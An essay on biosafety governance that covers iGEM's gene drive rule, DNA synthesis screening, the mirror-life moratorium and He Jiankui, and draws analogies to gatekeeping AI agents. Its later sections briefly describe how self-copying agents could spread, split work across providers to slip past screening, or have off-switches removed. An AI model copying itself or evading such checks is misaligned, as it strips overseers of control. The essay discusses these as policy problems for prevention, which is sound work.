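iGEM grew out of a workshop for students at MIT and had five teams in 2004. Salisbury, in *Synthetic Biology’s Global Competition Crowns Winners*, puts the number of students in 2026 at 5,000, and Imtiaz (2026), in *QGEM wins gold medal in Paris for second year in a row*, counts more than 430 teams at that November's final. The teams come from high schools and universities, and they share the genetic parts they make so that later teams can use them.

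Every iGEM team has to describe its project, the hazards and its precautions on a safety form. iGEM's *Competition/Deliverables/Safety Forms* (2021) set a June deadline for a first version and an October deadline for a final version signed by the team's lead scientist. Teams may use the organisms and parts on a "White List" without asking permission. iGEM's *Safety/White List* (2019) required permission for anything it did not explicitly mention, so a team had to ask before working on an unusual organism even if no rule specifically prohibited it.

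Outside experts check the projects too. According to *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*, one company runs software over the genetic parts to find hazardous ones, and another arranges for certified safety professionals to review every project. Serious concerns go to iGEM's Safety and Security Committee, whose volunteer members include current and former regulators from several countries.

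iGEM's *Safety Rules* (2020) barred teams from working with microbes from the two most dangerous risk groups and from releasing a project outside the laboratory, which included putting it in people. Breaking a rule can lead to immediate disqualification, and the committee can report a team to its university. The Canadian government has long had experts on the committee, and the Public Health Agency of Canada's *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* describes members reviewing forms during the year and disciplining teams at the final.

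### The gene drive that nobody noticed

Gene drives, which spread by biasing inheritance, can cross national borders. iGEM's safety specialists discussed the technique in September 2015 and assumed they had several years to write a policy. Soon afterwards, researchers published a proof of principle in yeast. Eleven months after that paper, a team from the University of Minnesota brought its own attempt at a gene drive to the 2016 final, according to *iGEM and Gene Drives* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2022).

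The students had designed one drive to delete a gene from yeast, turning it red, and a second to restore the gene and the original colour when someone added an antibiotic. They had thought about the ecological hazards and the ethics, and had got some components to work, but had not made a functioning drive. Leading researchers in the field did not consider the project dangerous, but iGEM still calls it a near miss because its staff learned about the work only when the students came to present it.

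Three checks had failed to catch the team's yeast gene drive. The team filled in the general safety form, but yeast is neither a pathogen nor an invasive species, so the form did not trigger closer scrutiny. The certified professional who reviewed the form did not flag it, and Millett and colleagues think many such reviewers had not heard of gene drives in June 2016. The university's biosafety office had no requirement to report gene drives and did not know about this one. Everyone was looking for hazards that resembled dangerous microbes, so the three checks together gave little more protection than one.

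The committee spent a good deal of time with the students and, during the event, drafted a policy that iGEM published in February 2017. The committee could move quickly because several members had already worked on gene drives elsewhere and iGEM knew whom to ask for a review.

### A definition by function

Millett and colleagues explain that iGEM wanted to define a gene drive by what it does, because a definition that named particular techniques would soon be out of date. The first version did this only partly, covering any use of a drive to affect offspring but also Cas9 and similar DNA-cutting enzymes in the genome of a sexually reproducing organism such as yeast.

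Three teams reported gene drive projects in 2017 and three more in 2018. The committee examined all six and found that none was a gene drive. Some teams were inserting an enzyme at a random place in the genome, which would not bias inheritance. Others were working on body cells, which do not pass genes to the next generation.

Millett and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limits of a functional definition, but the enzymes in the 2017 definition probably confused people more than the function did. A student who had put Cas9 into an animal's genome could reasonably have read that text as covering the project. The 2019 version opens with the function and excludes the two kinds of work that had caused the false reports. While writing their paper, Millett and colleagues noticed that readers might still take the 2019 definition's list of examples as complete, so iGEM added the words "not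 limited to".

### The "no, but" rule

iGEM's policy is that teams may not work on gene drives unless they persuade the committee to make an exception. Millett and colleagues call this a "no, but" rule. It is less strict than iGEM's bans on environmental release and human experiments, and stricter than its "yes, but" rules, which allow work such as research on antimicrobial resistance under conditions.

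A team that wants an exception has to show that the project is safe and that nothing will leave the laboratory. It must follow safeguards that gene drive researchers have published and buy its DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. It cannot put a complete drive into the shared collection of parts. The students and their adviser must also discuss the plan with a scientist who has done gene drive research and with a current or former regulator. The team bears the burden of proof, but it knows what it must prove and to whom.

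No iGEM team is known to have worked on a gene drive between the Minnesota project and early 2022, when Millett and colleagues published their account. They suggest that the rule sent a clear signal, that the extra paperwork put teams off, and that early training may have discouraged some from considering the idea. These explanations are plausible, but they hold only if more teams would have worked on gene drives without the rule.

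We don't know how many there would have been. If teams would have started gene drive projects at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in five seasons is

P(none in five seasons) = e^(−5r)

If the underlying rate were one project a year, the chance of the quiet period would be below 1%, and the rule would be the main explanation for it. At one project every five years, the chance would be about 37%, so the quiet period would be unsurprising. A single project in 2016 is too little evidence to tell which rate is right. Interest may also have faded because the idea was less novel after 2016.

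The six mistaken reports are better evidence of what the rule did, because they show that some students read it, took it seriously and came forward even when they did not have to. They cannot show how many others failed to come forward. Millett and colleagues acknowledge that many teams do not know or do not follow the rules, which is why iGEM also reviews each team's website. A team that hid a gene drive to the end would struggle to win anything, because judges reward work they can see.

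Gene drives may also be absent partly because students dropped safe projects when asking for an exception seemed too much trouble. In a history of its safety work, iGEM writes at one point that gene drives "were banned" after 2016, although it mentions the exception elsewhere. Busy students may well simplify the rule in the same way.

### After the students leave

iGEM hopes its former students will take careful habits into their careers, and many do become professional biologists. Most of its published evidence concerns students who are still competing. The share of teams with a safety section on their websites rose from 16% in 2008 to 100% in 2011, but from 2008 iGEM required answers to safety questions from any team that wanted a medal. Students who write about safety to qualify for a prize may stop when the prize is gone.

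Some teams have done safety research that no rule required. In 2013 students at the University of Lethbridge in Canada asked whether an unusual way of encoding a toxin could get past the DNA suppliers' checks. Two companies tested the sequences and caught them. In 2017 another Lethbridge team simulated a different kind of disguise, and none of the five participating companies recognised it. The students gave their results to the industry's screening group and worked with it on improvements.

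This conduct is impressive, but the competition may have attracted careful students instead of making students careful. To find out, researchers would have to follow former participants and compare them with similar students who never entered, for example on how often each group reported an unexpected hazard to a safety office. iGEM's history includes no such comparison, and Millett and Alexanian both worked for iGEM when they wrote about its gene drive policy. iGEM also teaches thousands of people each year to engineer organisms. If it spreads skill faster than caution, it could raise the total risk even if it made each participant more careful than an untrained person with the same skill.

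iGEM's power ends with its own contest. A team that dislikes the gene drive rule can work without entering, or enter something else. 刁 (2026), in *全球500余支队伍聚集，这一国际赛事在深圳举行*, reports that a separate synthetic biology contest in Shenzhen drew more than 500 teams from nine countries in August 2026. It has a track on ethics and social responsibility, so its organisers clearly care about the subject, but iGEM's committee has no authority there.

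### DNA suppliers as gatekeepers

People who don't care about iGEM medals usually still need DNA, and most laboratories order it from specialised companies, which can refuse to make it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice of screening DNA orders to the years after 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals and showed that gene synthesis could be misused. In the mid-2000s private groups wrote screening software that suppliers could adopt voluntarily.

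A supplier's software compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms, and a person reviews any close match. The supplier also checks that the customer belongs to a genuine institution or business. According to *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry group that Lethbridge's students worked with, make about 80% of the synthetic DNA used in research. A few companies can therefore apply one standard to many customers, including people who have never heard of iGEM.

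The 80% figure is more reassuring for accidents than for deliberate misuse. Honest customers choose a supplier by price and speed, and most will end up with one that screens, but someone with bad intentions will look for one that doesn't. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing biological disasters, addresses this problem in its goals for 2030, described in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of companies to screen orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that a bad actor can't easily tell which companies might let an order through.

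Screening is much more effective when buyers don't know which suppliers skip it. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders. A buyer who places a dangerous order with a random supplier has a 72% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9), but that chance falls to zero if the buyer knows which suppliers don't screen and orders from one of them.

In 2018 a European iGEM team wanted a bacterial gene from a Canadian supplier, but Canadian experts could not say whether the sale needed an export licence. The team instead bought from a company inside the European Union, where the question did not arise. The committee and the team's university had both approved the work, so nothing improper happened, but the case shows how easily even a cooperative buyer can avoid a check that applies in only one country.

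### American and European screening rules

On 5 November 2026 the White House made much of this voluntary practice a condition of federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

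To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. Its software must have passed tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The supplier must also verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A 2024 framework had already linked purchases to federal funding, but it relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under the new policy, one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, and violators may lose federal funding for up to five years.

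The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A supplier never sees what the machine makes, so the policy requires the machine itself to block any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. These machines are improving quickly. According to the Hoover Institution, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy saw a desktop printer at an iGEM final that was designed to control the production of 65,000 DNA fragments at once.

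王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped invent modern gene drives, also welcomed the change, but he thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a gap. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that the policy applies only to new machines, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any.

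The policy's largest gap, as with gain-of-function research, is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that companies that screen have had to compete with those that don't. This is why major American suppliers support a law for the whole market. In June, scientists and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Members of both parties have introduced bills, but Congress has not passed one.

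European rules are at an earlier stage. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both adopt it, according to the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act* page. The Council position described in EMJ's *Council Advances European Biotech Act Reforms* is on a companion law about modified microbes and organ processing, so it does not settle the screening duties. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an EU advisory body, wants to go further and license the people who may receive dangerous sequences, as governments do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs.

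Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening even without a treaty if the United States requires it for sales to the American market. This requirement would not affect suppliers that sell only in their own countries.

### Possible gatekeepers for AI agents

A gatekeeper needs to control something that builders want and see enough to recognise a dangerous request. Several kinds of organisation could fill part of this role for AI agents.

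| Possible gatekeeper | What developers want from it | What it could check | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Prizes and recognition | The agent's code and a description of its purpose | Do not enter |
| Model repository, a site where people share models | An audience | The model's files and documentation | Publish on another site |
| App store | Customers | The finished product and the permissions it asks for | Sell through a website |
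| Cloud provider, which rents out computers | Computing power | Who the customer is, how much computing they use and unusual network activity | Use their own computers or another provider |
| Company that runs a model for customers | The model's abilities | The agent's instructions and the actions it requests | Run a downloaded model |

Competitions for AI agents are the nearest equivalent to iGEM. Organisers could require a safety form, keep a list of approved tools and disqualify teams that release an agent onto the open internet. They could also teach students good habits at little cost and find out early what beginners are trying to build. But a contest would have no influence over a company already selling agents.

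App stores would reach more commercial developers, because rejection costs them sales. They would be most useful for screening ordinary consumer products, such as an assistant that asks for access to someone's bank account when it only needs their calendar. They would be much less useful against agents that have no customers, which might include the most dangerous ones.

Model repositories have a different weakness. A reviewer can often predict from a DNA sequence what the resulting protein will do, but the same model can run a harmless travel assistant or an agent that attacks networks, depending on the software and permissions somebody adds later. A repository could refuse a model trained specifically for crime, but it could not judge most of the agents people would build from a general-purpose one.

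The company that runs a model for customers is best placed to act like a DNA supplier, because every step the agent takes begins with a request to the company's computers. It could block a request or close an account. But like a supplier that sees only its own orders, it would miss an agent that split its work among several companies so that each part looked harmless. The companies would need a shared place to report suspicious activity, as the new American policy provides for DNA. They also profit from heavy use of their models, so an outside body would have to test their screening, as NIST will for DNA.

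Anyone who downloads a model can avoid that company, much as a laboratory with its own synthesiser can avoid a DNA supplier. American officials have tried to solve this problem in biology by putting the check inside the synthesiser. A similar check inside a downloaded model would be less secure, because the owner could remove it. But large downloaded models need powerful computers, which many people will rent. Cloud providers are therefore the best remaining gatekeepers for agents built on such models, even though they see less of what an agent is doing.

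### A "no, but" rule for self-copying agents

A "no, but" rule would suit a type of agent that is rarely needed and hard to recall. Agents that copy themselves onto new computers are a good candidate because they could spread far beyond where someone started them, which is also what made gene drives worrying.

Cloud providers could adopt the rule together. Their definition would start with the function, as iGEM's second attempt did. It would cover any agent that can start a lasting copy of itself, or of a successor, on a computer that its operator has not assigned to it, unless a person approves each copy. It would not name particular models or programming tools, because these would soon change. It would exclude backups and ordinary services that start extra copies on the customer's own account up to a fixed limit. Without those exclusions, thousands of developers might report routine software,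 as six student teams reported projects that were not gene drives.

A developer who wanted an exception would have to satisfy a committee that:

- the agent would run on a closed network, with no route to other people's computers;
- the network would enforce a maximum number of copies that the agent could not change;
- someone outside the network could switch off every copy, and had tested this first;
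- an engineer with experience of containing such programs and a current or former regulator had both gone through the plan with the developer.

Three requests show how this might work. A university group wants to release a self-copying agent on 20 isolated rented machines to learn how to detect such agents. The committee would probably agree. An online shop wants its customer-service agent to start up to 50 more copies on the shop's account during a sale. The shop would not need to ask, because the definition excludes this. A start-up wants its agent to open accounts with whichever cloud provider is cheapest and move itself there without asking anyone. The committee should refuse, because a person could approve each move in a minute and the start-up would lose very little.

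The providers could not rely on developers to come forward. The Minnesota students were open about their work, but iGEM missed it because nobody had asked the right question. Providers could ask every large customer directly whether an agent can copy itself, and look for accounts that software seems to have opened. They could review the rule each year, as iGEM does, because students needed only 11 months to turn a published experiment into a project.

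The committee's scope would have to stay small. Millett and colleagues warn that there are few gene drive experts and that a system based on consulting them may not work for a larger community. iGEM handled six reports in two years, and cloud providers have far more customers than iGEM has participants. If 1,000 out of a million customers asked for an exception, and each review took two experts one day, the reviews would take 2,000 working days, or about nine people's full-time work for a year. Large companies could staff that, but the same arrangement would not work for all agents that write and run code.

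The rule would also work only where providers enforced it. A provider that refused to join could advertise its refusal, and a developer with enough computers of their own would not need a provider's permission. An agent that broke into other people's machines would also bypass the rule, although providers could still look for its copies on the machines they rent out. A "no, but" rule could prevent careless experiments by people who want to keep their accounts, which was roughly the problem iGEM had in 2016. To stop a determined developer, governments would have to require every provider to take part and prosecute people who evaded the rule.

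## Whether a creation can be refused before it exists

iGEM's gene drive rule and the checks on DNA orders restrict work that people already know how to do. Mirror bacteria were still hypothetical in November 2026, according to Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, so biologists can still decide whether anyone should ever make them. They faced a similar choice in 2015, when leading researchers agreed that nobody should yet create babies with edited genes. Three years later, one scientist did it anyway.

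### Why mirror bacteria might spread

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. The two forms have the same parts, but one may not fit where the other does, just as a left glove does not fit a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed units and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. With suitable food, it would work just like the ordinary bacterium it copied, because its parts would still fit one another. But many natural defences against bacteria depend on their molecules fitting those of the bacterium, and a mirror bacterium's would not fit.

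The 38 scientists who urged in 2024 that nobody create mirror bacteria explained the danger in *Science*. Bacteria regularly enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them after recognising the shapes of their molecules. But *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibody production. Mirror bacteria that escaped recognition might multiply unchecked. They also might not need special adaptations to each host, so a single strain could infect people, livestock and crops.

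Outdoors, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat them. Mirror bacteria would struggle to use some of the food around them, but they could use other common nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues, who call their analysis "necessarily uncertain", could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including people.

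Medicine would be of limited help. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that most existing antibiotics would not work, because they too depend on handedness. Companies could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but this would take time, and nobody could treat every wild species at risk.

### Builders who changed their minds

Scientists had noticed the danger long before 2024. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes a 1992 warning in *Science* that "the synthesisers of life" should think about immunity to attack before they started. Yet as recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that wanted to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related projects.

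Kate Adamala, the first author of the 2024 warning, had worked toward creating mirror cells. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that she came to fear irreversible ecological damage and loss of life. Others in the group had also hoped to create mirror bacteria one day, and most of its 38 members at first doubted that the risk was serious. They changed their minds after making the first detailed examination of it. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that it is rare for scientists to warn against a technology that some of them had spent years working toward.

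This kind of testimony is persuasive because the people giving it lose something if they are right. But people who end up disagreeing with a joint warning don't sign it, so the 38 signatures don't show what share of experts would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

The researchers were also giving up a distant goal, which is easier than giving up a finished product. The Congressional Research Service (2025) cites the group's estimate that making mirror life within ten years would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which ran for 13 years and cost about $3.8 billion, almost a thousand times the 2019 grant.

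Adamala and colleagues wanted institutions to forbid research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders to announce that they would not pay for it. They would refuse even a mirror bacterium with built-in safeguards, because someone who had one could remove the safeguards. Mark Davis, a Stanford immunologist in the group, was blunter in an interview with Stanford University (2024): "Let's not go there. It's not worth the risk." The group proposed no new limits on other research into mirror molecules, some of which might become long-lasting medicines. They offered these recommendations as a starting point and invited other experts to find mistakes.

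### From a warning to a funding ban

The warning gathered support quickly. At the fiftieth-anniversary Asilomar meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 people signed an entreaty asking that nobody create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. According to a participant's account from the MIT Media Lab, about 300 people attended, so roughly a third signed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that hundreds of scientists, ethicists, security experts and policymakers agreed that safeguards were needed, at Asilomar and at a later meeting in Paris.

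Ireland reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. Several American funders said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The scientists behind the warning believe nobody is currently trying to make mirror bacteria.

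On 9 March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, published *Mirror Life*, a brief that rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of a self-replicating mirror organism as "extraordinarily high". It recommends that governments define red lines together, perhaps in a dedicated global forum, well before anyone could build such an organism. The brief also notes that laboratories have already made several of the basic parts, and that further progress could lower the cost and let more people try.

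The only firm rule by late 2026 was the American ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which a six-word footnote extends to mirror organisms. The footnote does not define "mirror organisms" or mention the parts needed to make one. According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life by September. A privately funded laboratory could still try to create it, although few could afford to for now.

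An international effort to write stronger rules has begun. Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists four leaders, from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China. The Chinese co-chair, Chenli Liu, runs a large research institute in Shenzhen and was one of the 38. His role matters because a refusal by American and European scientists alone would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, also seeks a worldwide arrangement in which every country or group able to create mirror life chooses not to. RAND argues that nobody could contain the knowledge once someone had made a viable organism, and that prevention is therefore the only reliable defence.

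Supporters have also tried to avoid the complaint that a few experts decided everything in private. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a discussion in which participants took Asilomar and the gain-of-function dispute as warnings against elitism and secrecy. Even so, most people debating mirror life are scientists and policy specialists, and no public body like the Cambridge review board has yet examined the question.

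### Doubts about the danger and the stopping point

Some scientists think a ban is premature, and the evidence has a gap. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but Ireland describes the case that they would evade immune systems as less certain. Immune systems rely partly on glycans, a class of sugars, to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones. Glycans vary in handedness between species, so immune systems may cope with unfamiliar forms better than the warning assumes.

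The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, has drawn up a list of experiments to close this gap. Researchers could test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules without making anything that can reproduce. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who works on biosecurity at the centre, wants the results even if they show that the danger is smaller than people feared.

A simple calculation shows how much such a result could change. A worldwide disaster would require several things to go wrong in turn, so its probability, once someone had released a mirror bacterium, is

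P(disaster) = P(survives outdoors) × P(evades immunity, if it survives) × P(spreads beyond control, if it does both)

If the three steps had invented probabilities of 50%, 60% and 50%, the overall risk would be 15%. If experiments cut the middle figure to 6%, the risk would fall to 1.5%, which would still be intolerable for a small benefit. Doubts about one step are therefore a good reason to run the experiments and wait for the results before building.

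Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, raised a different objection in *Nature* in 2025. He argued that the distant prospect of a mirror organism should not stop useful research on mirror molecules. Zhu has an obvious interest in continuing this research, but he also knows better than most how much work a mirror organism would still require. Like Zhu, the 38 want most research on mirror molecules to continue, but they disagree with him about how far researchers should be allowed to go.

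Adamala and colleagues would have research stop before anyone makes a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Some scientists would have it stop earlier, before anyone makes a mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror version could help laboratories produce mirror molecules without living cells, but it could also bring mirror life closer. Fady would prefer that nobody make one, though he could accept it if researchers never put it into an organism or a synthetic cell.

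A useful upstream stopping point has to meet three conditions. Everyone who wants the dangerous result must pass through it, few harmless projects should need to, and outsiders should be able to tell when somebody has crossed it. The mirror ribosome meets the second condition poorly because some chemists want it for legitimate work. A complete mirror genome meets it better because it has fewer other uses. But a later stopping point leaves less time to respond when a laboratory crosses it. Governments would have a decade to react if the remaining work took ten years, but if it took six months, they might not even finish an investigation. This is why Adamala and colleagues want several difficult, expensive and slow steps to remain between permitted research and a living mirror bacterium.

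Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation GESDA, prefers a few clear, narrow limits to broad frameworks that try to foresee every danger. In GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* he also worries that public accounts of mirror biology claim more than the science supports. A narrow rule would be easier to agree on, and Fady thinks one is already available, namely to do no research aimed directly at creating mirror life. But such a rule depends on what researchers intend, so a team that built every part for another purpose would not break it until the last step.

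Restricting funding might be a more practical control. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that research funders coordinate to limit support for the riskiest mirror biology at the application stage. That would work well against a programme costing billions of dollars, as long as the cost stayed high and no rich sponsor funded it alone.

Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe has noticed that many of the people she consults think it is too early to act, and she asks what signs would show that it no longer is. The philosopher David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): while a technology is new enough to change easily, nobody can foresee its harms well, and by the time the harms are clear, people depend on it. A decision about mirror life comes while the technology is still easy to change, so any rule has to be based on predictions.

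### The refusal that He Jiankui broke

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that a child born from them can pass the changes on. In December 2015 scientists from several countries met in Washington to discuss it. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use the technique in patients until researchers had resolved the safety and effectiveness questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They did not rule out laboratory research on embryos.

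UNESCO's bioethics committee had taken a firmer position that October. UN News (2015) reports that it opposed any edit that descendants would inherit and feared that such changes would "renew eugenics". The committee also called for a moratorium at least until the methods were proven safe and effective. UNESCO reminded governments of this call in a 2018 statement (reposted by CSSP-JNU, an Indian research centre, 2018).

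Part of the scientific establishment relaxed its position in 2017, when a committee of the American national academies concluded that clinical trials might be acceptable for serious inherited diseases, under strict conditions and with no reasonable alternative. This view was defensible, but it let a scientist who wanted to go ahead argue that his case was an exception.

On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that his team had edited the embryos of twin girls who had since been born. A third child from the project was born the following year. The team had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, because the twins' father carried the virus. Doctors already had safe ways to keep a father from passing on HIV, so the editing exposed the twins to an unknown risk for little benefit. He should not have gone ahead under any reading of the 2015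 conditions or the 2017 exceptions.

In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China later made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* describes this change as a retrospective justification for jailing him. Under a guideline the science ministry issued in 2024, any clinical research on heritable editing is "irresponsible and not permitted", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Irresponsible’: China bans clinical research on germline human gene editing* (2024).

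The refusal failed partly because little stood in his way. The editing tools were cheap and widely available, fertility clinics already knew how to implant embryos, and he could keep the work quiet. The last clear stopping point was the transfer of an edited embryo to the womb, which many clinics could perform. Nobody had the job of deciding whether the 2015 conditions had been met, so a scientist could decide that for himself.

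In March 2019, 18 researchers and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical use of heritable gene editing, perhaps for five years, after which each country could decide publicly for itself. The signatories included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, pioneers of the main editing method, and Paul Berg, who had organised the recombinant DNA pause 45 years earlier. Jennifer Doudna, who later shared a Nobel Prize with Charpentier for the method, did not sign and preferred strict regulation. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. Their reasons were commercial as well as ethical, since another scandal could damage public trust in gene therapies whose effects patients' children do not inherit.

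No worldwide treaty on heritable editing has followed. A 1997 European convention forbids the practice in countries that have ratified it, but China, Britain and the United States have not. Since late 2015, the US Congress has relied on annual spending laws that prevent the drug regulator from considering applications for trials of heritable editing. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe enough to use. It presents itself as a research company and says it will not rush, but its investors have an interest in the moratorium ending.

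This record is less discouraging than it first looks, because governments and researchers responded to one scientist's violation by strengthening the refusal. They had time to do so because the edits could spread only through the children's descendants. There would be no similar second chance if a mirror bacterium established itself in the wild, because nobody could recall it, even though prison may deter other scientists from making another.

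### Mirror bacteria, edited babies and AI agents

AI agents share some features with both biological cases. The table compares them on five points that affect how hard it is to refuse.

| | Mirror bacteria | Babies with edited genes | Fully autonomous AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit forgone | Small, because chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways | Small for most couples, who can choose among unedited embryos, and larger for a few who can't | Large for agents in general, but nobody has shown much benefit from removing human control |
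| Agreement among builders | Known builders gave up the goal, though they and others differ over related research | Most leading researchers opposed early use, and one went ahead | Developers disagree, and several chief executives want a slower pace but not a refusal |
| Distance from feasibility | 10 to 30 years | None by 2018 | None for modest agents, and unknown for ones that nobody could stop |
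| Money at stake | Research grants | Fertility clinics and a few start-ups | Major products of leading companies |
| Safe stopping point upstream | A complete mirror genome or set of proteins, and perhaps the ribosome | None that every clinic would have to pass before the womb | Large training runs for the most capable models, but none for software built around an existing one |

Mirror life is about as easy to refuse as a technology could be, because it has few uses, no customers and no one close to finishing it. The success of the refusal so far is therefore weak evidence that people would refuse something they wanted. Refusing will be harder if a laboratory can one day make mirror bacteria within a year and a company has found a profitable use for them, and nobody has yet refused mirror life under those conditions.

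Heritable editing is a better guide to what happens when the tools are ready. Most researchers who could have gone ahead held back, which suggests that professional norms and the threat of disgrace have some effect. But a single exception was enough to end the refusal. AI agents have far more potential builders than embryo editing had in 2018, and those builders do not need a clinic, a doctor or willing parents.

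The money in agentic AI gives people a reason to build it and funds those who argue that building it is safe. Academic biologists who gave up mirror cells could turn to other research, but an AI company that gave up its best-selling agents might not survive. Companies would find it easier to give up a feature they don't yet sell. A ban on removing an agent's off-switch would therefore meet less resistance than a ban on agents that write their own code, because many customers already use those agents every day.

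Superintelligence and fully autonomous agents differ even more in where someone could stop them before they exist. Building superintelligence will probably require a very large training run, which takes scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. Such a run resembles the complete mirror genome in that most harmless AI projects don't need it and outsiders have some chance of detecting it. The comparison is imperfect because better algorithms keep lowering the computing power required. Someone who wants a fully autonomous agent needs only to take a model that somebody else has trained and give it permission to run code without supervision. Anyone can do this in private, much as any fertility clinic could implant an embryo.

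For this reason, the mirror life appeal is a closer precedent for the Statement on Superintelligence than for a ban on fully autonomous agents. Superintelligence, like mirror life, does not exist yet and has an identifiable step before it. However, the people trying to build it want it badly and expect it much sooner than anyone expects mirror life, so they are unlikely to give it up as readily as Adamala gave up mirror cells.

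### Who has to prove what

When nobody knows how dangerous a creation would be, the decision often depends on who has to prove their case. Usually, people may build what they like until critics show that it is too dangerous. Supporters of refusal would instead require someone to show that a creation is safe enough before anyone may build it.

Suppose officials would accept a one in 100 chance of disaster, and informed estimates range from one in 1,000 to one in 10. Neither critics nor builders can show whether the chance is above or below the limit, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. The work goes ahead if critics must show that the chance is too high, and stops if builders must show that it is low enough.

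How much builders should have to prove depends on what they offer. Going ahead is worthwhile only if

chance of disaster × size of the loss < benefit over the safest alternative

The burden of proof can be much heavier for mirror life than for an AI agent because mirror life may offer a much smaller benefit. Suppose, hypothetically, that a disaster would cost $100 trillion. If mirror bacteria were worth $1 billion more than other ways of making the same molecules, their builders would have to show that the chance of disaster was below one in 100,000. An AI agent that added $1 trillion to the economy could justify a chance of up to one in 100.

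The main appeals would all place the burden on builders, but they would lift their refusals on different conditions:

- Adamala and colleagues want "compelling evidence" that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers.
- The Asilomar entreaty requires research that "convincingly demonstrates" the absence of severe risks.
- The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence requires "broad scientific consensus" that development will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

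Adamala and colleagues would refuse a mirror bacterium even with safeguards, so its builders would have to show that it would be harmless if it escaped. The signatories of the Statement could accept a superintelligence that would be dangerous without control, provided scientists agreed that people could control it. AI developers therefore have an additional way to meet the burden of proof, but outsiders also have to check that the control method will keep working for as long as the system runs.

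The Statement also gives the public a larger role. It would require public support even for a system that every scientist trusted. If immunologists and ecologists found that mirror life was safe, the two biological appeals would give nobody else a reason to object. The 2015 summit similarly asked for both evidence of safety and broad agreement in society. Requiring public support would have pleased the critics of the first Asilomar conference, but it makes the halt harder to end, since people may object to superintelligence for reasons that no safety test could address.

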